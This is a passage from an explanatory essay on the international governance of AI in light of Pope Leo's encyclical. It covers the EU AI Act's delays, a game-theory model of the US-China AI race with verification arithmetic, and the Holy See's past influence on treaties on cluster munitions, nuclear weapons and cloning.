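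However, a company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulators. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, and it largely leaves out research done before a product reaches the market. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model in another country and use it internally, and the Commission would have little power to intervene. Leo might also question the Commission's independence, since it regulates AI companies while trying to build up a European AI industry.

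The EU has also delayed some of its own rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties because they feared that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. In 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

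The change means that the woman whose bank refused her a loan must wait 16 months longer for the Act's rules on human oversight, although she can still rely on data protection law. Waiting for the standards was a fair reason for some delay, because a company cannot show that it follows standards that are unfinished. But the delay also shows that politicians can postpone even a binding law when they fear falling behind.

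### What African governments ask for

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. It mainly wants Africans to be able to build and use AI in farming, health and education, and calls for investment in data, computing power and skills. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, proposed a $60 billion fund for this, using public, private and charitable money. Meta alone invested more than that in 2025, mostly in data centres and computing equipment. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people and, by common estimates, about 1 per cent of global data centre capacity.

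This agrees with Leo's teaching that algorithms and data are among the goods meant for everyone, but it complicates his request for oversight. A health minister in Malawi may worry less about an overly powerful model than about having no model that understands Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. She would see little reason to pay for an international body that provided inspectors but no computing power.

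The UN's yearly Dialogue has capacity gaps in developing countries on its agenda, as *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes, but a two-day meeting cannot supply chips. It is understandable that ten African states joined WAICO, whatever they think of Chinese censorship. They may end up depending on Chinese suppliers as others depend on American ones, and Leo has called such dependence a form of colonialism. Owning some of the computers they use and keeping important data in their own countries would reduce the risk, and African governments want to do both.

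### A country that holds back may lose

Trump has refused to regulate AI on the grounds that this would give China a technological advantage, according to The Daily Beast's *Pope Leo Issues Stark Warning to Donald Trump on Artificial Intelligence*. A simple model from game theory shows why the argument is so persuasive. Suppose each country can limit its AI development or race ahead, and the numbers show how good each result is for it:

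| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US limits** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **The US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The United States does better by racing whether China limits its development (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). China can reason the same way. Both therefore race and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both limited development. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and appeals to conscience do not solve it, because a government that restrains itself may get the worst result.

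An earlier moratorium on nuclear testing gives the objection some support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. President Kennedy complained afterwards that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never happen.

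In the model, however, limits make a country lose its lead, and many limits would not. A country six months ahead could require three months of testing and still be ahead. Trump evidently does not expect outside auditors to make the six companies lose the race. China's chatbot rules have not stopped its companies from competing, so an American company that accepted some rules would be competing with companies that also have rules to follow.

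The model also assumes that racing is safe for the winner. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, The Tablet reported. Suppose a country that races alone has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster worth −10 to it. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, less than the 3 it would get if both countries held back. A government that believed this would want to limit its AI development as long as its rival did too. If the rival raced anyway, a country that held back would lose the benefits and still face much of the danger.

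Governments can also be wrong about their rivals. In 1960 many American politicians, including Kennedy, believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. This information removed one reason to build more missiles.

### What an agreement would have to provide

Leo blames the race on a "culture of power" (Fortune, 2026) and, in the encyclical, on a desire for "geopolitical or commercial dominance" (quoted in Knowledge Hub Media's *Disarm AI*). Officials who defend the race usually talk about fear instead. In the table, the fear is of the 0 that a country gets if it alone holds back, and the desire for dominance is for the 4 that it gets if it alone races. An agreement must protect each country from the 0 to satisfy the officials, while satisfying Leo requires each country to give up trying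 for the 4.

Inspections can help with both. Suppose that when a country is caught cheating, its rival starts racing again and both end up with 1. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one third. But if a government values dominance at 10 instead of 4, *q* has to be above seven in nine, or about 78 per cent. The more governments want to dominate, the better the inspections must be. Leo's appeal to change what governments want is therefore more practical than it sounds, because if it succeeded, imperfect inspections would be good enough.

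Inspectors would also have to find a violation early enough for the rival to respond. If a secret training run takes 100 days and the rival needs 60 days to restart its own programme, inspectors have 40 days to discover the run, so annual visits would be too infrequent. The limits would have to cover military and intelligence laboratories as well as companies, or each government would suspect the other of moving the work there.

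Reciprocity means that each country's restraint depends on the other's. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty let any of them withdraw with three months' notice if its supreme interests were in danger. This promise was easier to trust than the one made in 1958, partly because the treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. Training an AI model is more like an underground test, so a similar agreement on AI would need on-site inspectors or monitoring equipment that both sides trusted.

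An agreement between the two powers could satisfy both of them without meeting Leo's requests. Under the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, each country's inspectors examined the other's missiles, and no other country took part. A similar AI agreement would slow the race, but an African government would have to trust the results without being able to check them, and the two largest suppliers might divide the market between them. Leo's request for shared standards and independent oversight implies at least that outsiders help write the tests and see the findings. His concern for access implies that other countries can also use the models that pass.

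The United States and China would find it easiest to start with agreements that neither gains much from breaking. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither could check that the other complied. Hürriyet Daily News lists attacks on infrastructure and help with biological weapons among the dangers that concern both countries. An agreement on tools for attacking power grids would need strict inspections, because each country might want to keep its own. Modest checks might be enough for an agreement on biological weapons, since neither country wants a terrorist to get instructions for a virus from a chatbot.

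## How far the Holy See has influenced international agreements

The United States and China can reach an agreement on biological weapons without the pope, who can only try to persuade them. The Holy See has tried to persuade governments before, in campaigns over cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and human cloning. Its diplomats' aims in each case are easy to find out, but their influence is harder to judge because other governments usually wanted the same outcome.

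### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller bombs, sometimes hundreds of them. Some fail to explode and remain in fields, where a farmer or a child may later set them off. Governments had discussed the problem for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they now discuss autonomous weapons, but had made little progress. In the summer of 2006, Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon. That November, during the convention's review conference, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference.

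A core group of seven led the negotiations that followed: Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, shows how much they gained by writing the drafts. At the first conference, in Oslo, 46 countries had promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which let any army claim that the harm from its own weapons was acceptable. The core group left those words out of the definition it presented in Vienna ten months later, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exception. On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin.

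The Holy See signed and ratified the Convention on Cluster Munitions on the day it opened for signature, 3 December 2008. Archbishop Dominique Mamberti said this was meant to send "a powerful political signal" (Vatican Information Service, 2008). The Holy See has argued for a strict reading of the convention ever since. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Holy See Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, it holds that members may not invest in making the weapons, help use them in joint operations, or let an ally store them on their territory. Its view on joint operations was contentious because the United States had pressed its allies hard on the issue. Vatican City law also sets a prison sentence of at least 20 years for using cluster munitions in a war, although the Holy See has never owned any.

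The Convention on Cluster Munitions would very probably exist without the Holy See. Norway called the first conference, campaigners and survivors kept up the pressure, and Belgium had already passed the first national ban (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Dublin, 30 May 2008*). The table of contents of *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a longer history funded by Norway, lists chapters on Norway and Lebanon but none on the Holy See. The Holy See's most likely contribution was credibility. It had no army to protect and no arms industry, and its presence plausibly made it harder to dismiss the campaign as a project of a few rich northern countries, though nobody can measure that effect.

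China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not join the cluster munitions treaty. It had 112 members in September 2023, according to Angelus News. Lithuania has since left, and Balestrero (2025) welcomed Vanuatu to the treaty in *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, but treaty members have destroyed well over a million of them.

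States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are now roughly where Norway was in November 2006, after a review conference that committed nobody to a ban. If they take the issue outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, its members might respond as they did in 2007, when the Oslo talks were under way and they suddenly agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. They argued about it for four years and adopted nothing. The Holy See could join a core group again, but some government would have to call the first conference, as Norway did.

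### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It grew out of three conferences, in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Francis sent a message to the third. At the negotiating conference in July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The Holy See had a vote there and voted in favour. It ratified the treaty on 20 September 2017, the first day it could, along with Guyana and Thailand. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

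The vote would have passed without the Holy See, and Austria, Mexico and a few others had done most of the organising. The Church contributed by changing its own teaching. In 1982 John Paul II said that nuclear deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. Cusimano Love recalls that the American bishops accepted it the following year on strict conditions. In November 2017 Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons. Leo has kept that position, and in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas* he calls the idea that security depends on deterrence an "erroneous belief".

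None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Italy, Spain, Portugal and Poland, all NATO members with large Catholic majorities, did not take part in the negotiations. Italy, which surrounds Vatican City, is widely reported to have American nuclear bombs at two of its air bases. Austria, Ireland and Mexico joined, but they belong to no nuclear alliance and had opposed the weapons for decades. Membership in a nuclear alliance was therefore a better predictor of a country's position than its religion.

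An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, though it might make reckless development less respectable.

### Human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means producing a baby with the same genes as an existing person. The idea had almost universal support, according to Fox News (2015). The United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See wanted the treaty to ban therapeutic cloning too, in which scientists create an embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells. Their reason was that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would have let laboratories create cloned embryos as long as none were born, and the Church regards destroying an embryo as killing.

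In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question of human cloning. A year later it gave up on a treaty. Italy then proposed a declaration, which replaced a Costa Rican draft for a full ban and a Belgian draft for a partial ban, according to a United Nations record. The committee approved the declaration by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. DRZE's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning (Resolution 59/280)* reports that the full Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The non-binding declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

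A source at the Holy See's UN mission told the National Catholic Register that the Vatican would have preferred a vote on a treaty, but that this "was impossible". Norway's ambassador told Voice of America that Norway agreed with the principle but voted against the declaration because it wanted a binding convention.

The campaign for a total ban changed the result, though perhaps not as its supporters hoped. The Washington Times (2005) attributes the failure of the Franco-German plan to the Bush administration's fight for a broader ban. The Holy See had no vote, so the talks might well have failed without it. But its side gave up a good chance of a binding ban on cloning babies and got a text that Britain could ignore. The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol against reproductive cloning had already shown that a narrower treaty was possible.

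Supporters of both drafts of the cloning treaty believed in human dignity but could not agree on what to ban. Pope Leo said in October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but the cloning negotiations show that shared principles do not guarantee agreement on rules. The Holy See has been more flexible on autonomous weapons than it was on cloning, since it would ban some and regulate others. Francis's proposal for a single treaty covering all forms of AI would be more likely to fail, as the cloning treaty did.

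### A dispute the pope did help to settle

The clearest case of papal influence on an international agreement is John Paul II's mediation between Argentina and Chile. In December 1978 Argentina was about to attack Chile over three small islands in the Beagle Channel. The pope sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè, both governments accepted papal mediation, and in 1984 they signed a treaty at the Vatican. Both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic and both wanted a way out of the conflict, but neither condition holds for the United States and China.

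### Did *Laudato Si'* change opinions on climate?

A pope can also try to influence governments through their voters. The best evidence on how well this works concerns *Laudato Si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment, which the Vatican published on 18 June 2015. Because researchers knew it was coming, they could question Americans before and after its release.

For *The Francis Effect* (2015), a team from Yale and George Mason universities questioned the same group of roughly 900 to 1,000 people in the spring and again in October. The share of Catholics who were certain that global warming was happening rose from 31 to 44 per cent, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015). About a third of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views, most of them only a little. Half of those he had influenced said they had become more concerned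 and 8 per cent said less, the National Catholic Reporter wrote. However, Francis also toured the United States that September, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference, so the changes cannot be attributed to the encyclical alone.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* summarises a less encouraging result from University of Pennsylvania researchers, who interviewed 1,381 people in the week before publication and 1,374 two weeks after it. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned overall than people who had not. Having heard of it was associated with more worry about the climate among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also gave the pope less credibility on the subject.

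These differences were small, and they do not prove that the encyclical divided anyone, because people with strong opinions may follow the news more closely. The researchers therefore looked at 602 people they had interviewed both times. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more divided about the climate, but people again adjusted their view of the pope's credibility to fit their politics. There is therefore better evidence that the encyclical polarised opinion about Francis than that it polarised opinion about the climate.

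Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, reanalysed the Yale and George Mason survey, comparing Catholics who attended church every week with everyone else. Support for climate action grew more among the churchgoers. They also became more likely to see global warming as a religious issue, and the sceptics among them became more certain that it was real, though these two results fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067 and 0.079; the usual threshold is 0.05). People's support for action followed their beliefs about the facts more closely than their sense of religious duty. If the same is true of AI, Leo would gain more by convincing Catholics that a danger is real than by telling them they have a duty to prevent it, although he has more authority on moral questions than on factual ones.

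*Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) used the same survey and found that, among people already worried about the climate, those who had heard more of Francis's message were more likely to reward companies for helping and more willing to join a campaign. It found no significant effect on contacting government officials, which is probably what a campaign for a treaty needs most.

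Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash (2023), in *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, tested the effect of the pope's name in an Italian experiment. They randomly divided 1,200 people into three groups and showed them the same moral argument for taxing meat, attributed to Francis, to a philosophy professor or to no one. They asked whether people would give €20 to a group campaigning for the tax. Francis's name made no difference overall, even among Catholics, and it slightly reduced support among the most religious. A meat tax is a demanding proposal for Italians, so a milder one might have done better.

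Landrum (2022), a review of the American research, found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives reacted differently to Francis, and small, possibly temporary rises in overall concern about climate change. By 2023, American Catholics were no more likely than other Americans to call climate change a serious problem, according to The Evangelist's *Poll* (2023).

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, six months after Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, his encyclical on the environment. The encyclical may have helped bring about the agreement, but the United States and China had already announced their climate targets together in November 2014. The Holy See did not join the agreement until 2022.

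### Polls since *Magnifica Humanitas*

There seems to be no comparable study of Leo's encyclical yet. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 American adults in the week after its publication. Of these, 83 per cent agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain and does not know from within what love or responsibility means, and 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, presented the 83 per cent as agreeing with the pope. The statement comes from his encyclical, but the printed question did not name him, and many people probably held that view before he wrote it.

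Leo starts from a strong position. In a survey taken that same week, 78 per cent of American Catholics viewed him favourably, although the gap between Republicans and Democrats was growing, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (2026). About half thought Trump had been too critical of Leo, while 19 per cent thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026). The survey was taken before Trump called concerns about AI safety a hoax in September. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, Leo may mainly encourage people who already agree with him.

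### Minerva Dialogues, Rome Call and commission

Besides making public appeals, the Vatican has held the Minerva Dialogues since about 2016. These are private meetings in Rome between churchmen, scholars and people from technology companies. Because the meetings are private, outsiders can't tell whether they ever led an executive to change a product. Technology companies may also have influenced the Vatican. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) points out that Leo describes AI as something that "grows" on a structure programmers build, which is how Anthropic describes it.

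The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Cisco and Salesforce signed it later, as did Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and other religious leaders. The signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

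Microsoft gave up little by signing the Rome Call, because it had already published the same six principles under slightly different names in 2018. Critics can quote the pledge, but it has no inspectors or penalties. In August 2025 journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and the next month cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reporting and the company's own review led to this decision, more than five years after Microsoft promised to respect privacy.

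The AI commission that Leo approved in May 2026 could align what Vatican diplomats ask for with what the Pontifical Academy for Life asks companies to sign, but it has no power over anyone outside the Vatican. The Associated Press reported that the October 2026 meeting with the Future of Life Institute gave commission members a chance to talk to AI experts.

### Is the Vatican too close to its partners?

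The invitation to Anthropic's Christopher Olah to help present the encyclical drew criticism before the event. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such partnerships make him nervous because AI companies would love religious communities to put an "ethical imprimatur" on their work. Carozza has firsthand experience of the problem as chair of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions about what people may post.

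Andrea Ciucci, a priest and the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, said that people who create a technology must bear responsibility for it, "so we need to talk to them". Companies also know things about their models that nobody else does. Cusimano Love, who advises the Holy See's UN mission, says the Church can speak frankly because it sells no AI. That is true, but the Vatican does benefit from working with these companies. Microsoft, for example, helped it make a detailed digital model of St Peter's Basilica, which they presented in November 2024.

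Leo calls the dominant companies monopolies in the encyclical, which is not the gentler treatment they may have hoped for. The greater risk is that he will seem to favour one company over its competitors. Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its rivals, so a place beside the pope was good publicity for it, whatever the Vatican intended. Four months later, Leo criticised the head of Nvidia by name.

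The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has no AI model to sell, but it wants particular policies, including a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Officials who reject those policies may assume that Pope Leo backs them. He reduced this risk in October by not endorsing a pause.

It is reasonable for the Vatican to talk to companies as long as it also listens to others, such as people harmed by AI. In October 2007, during the cluster munitions campaign, Serbia and the UN's development agency held a conference in Belgrade for countries where the bombs had fallen. Thirty-seven governments attended, 22 of them from affected countries, and they listened to survivors. Borrie thinks this strengthened the campaign's legitimacy. The Vatican could hold a similar meeting for people wrongly refused a loan, suspended from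 a job or put on a police list by software, and invite the companies to listen.
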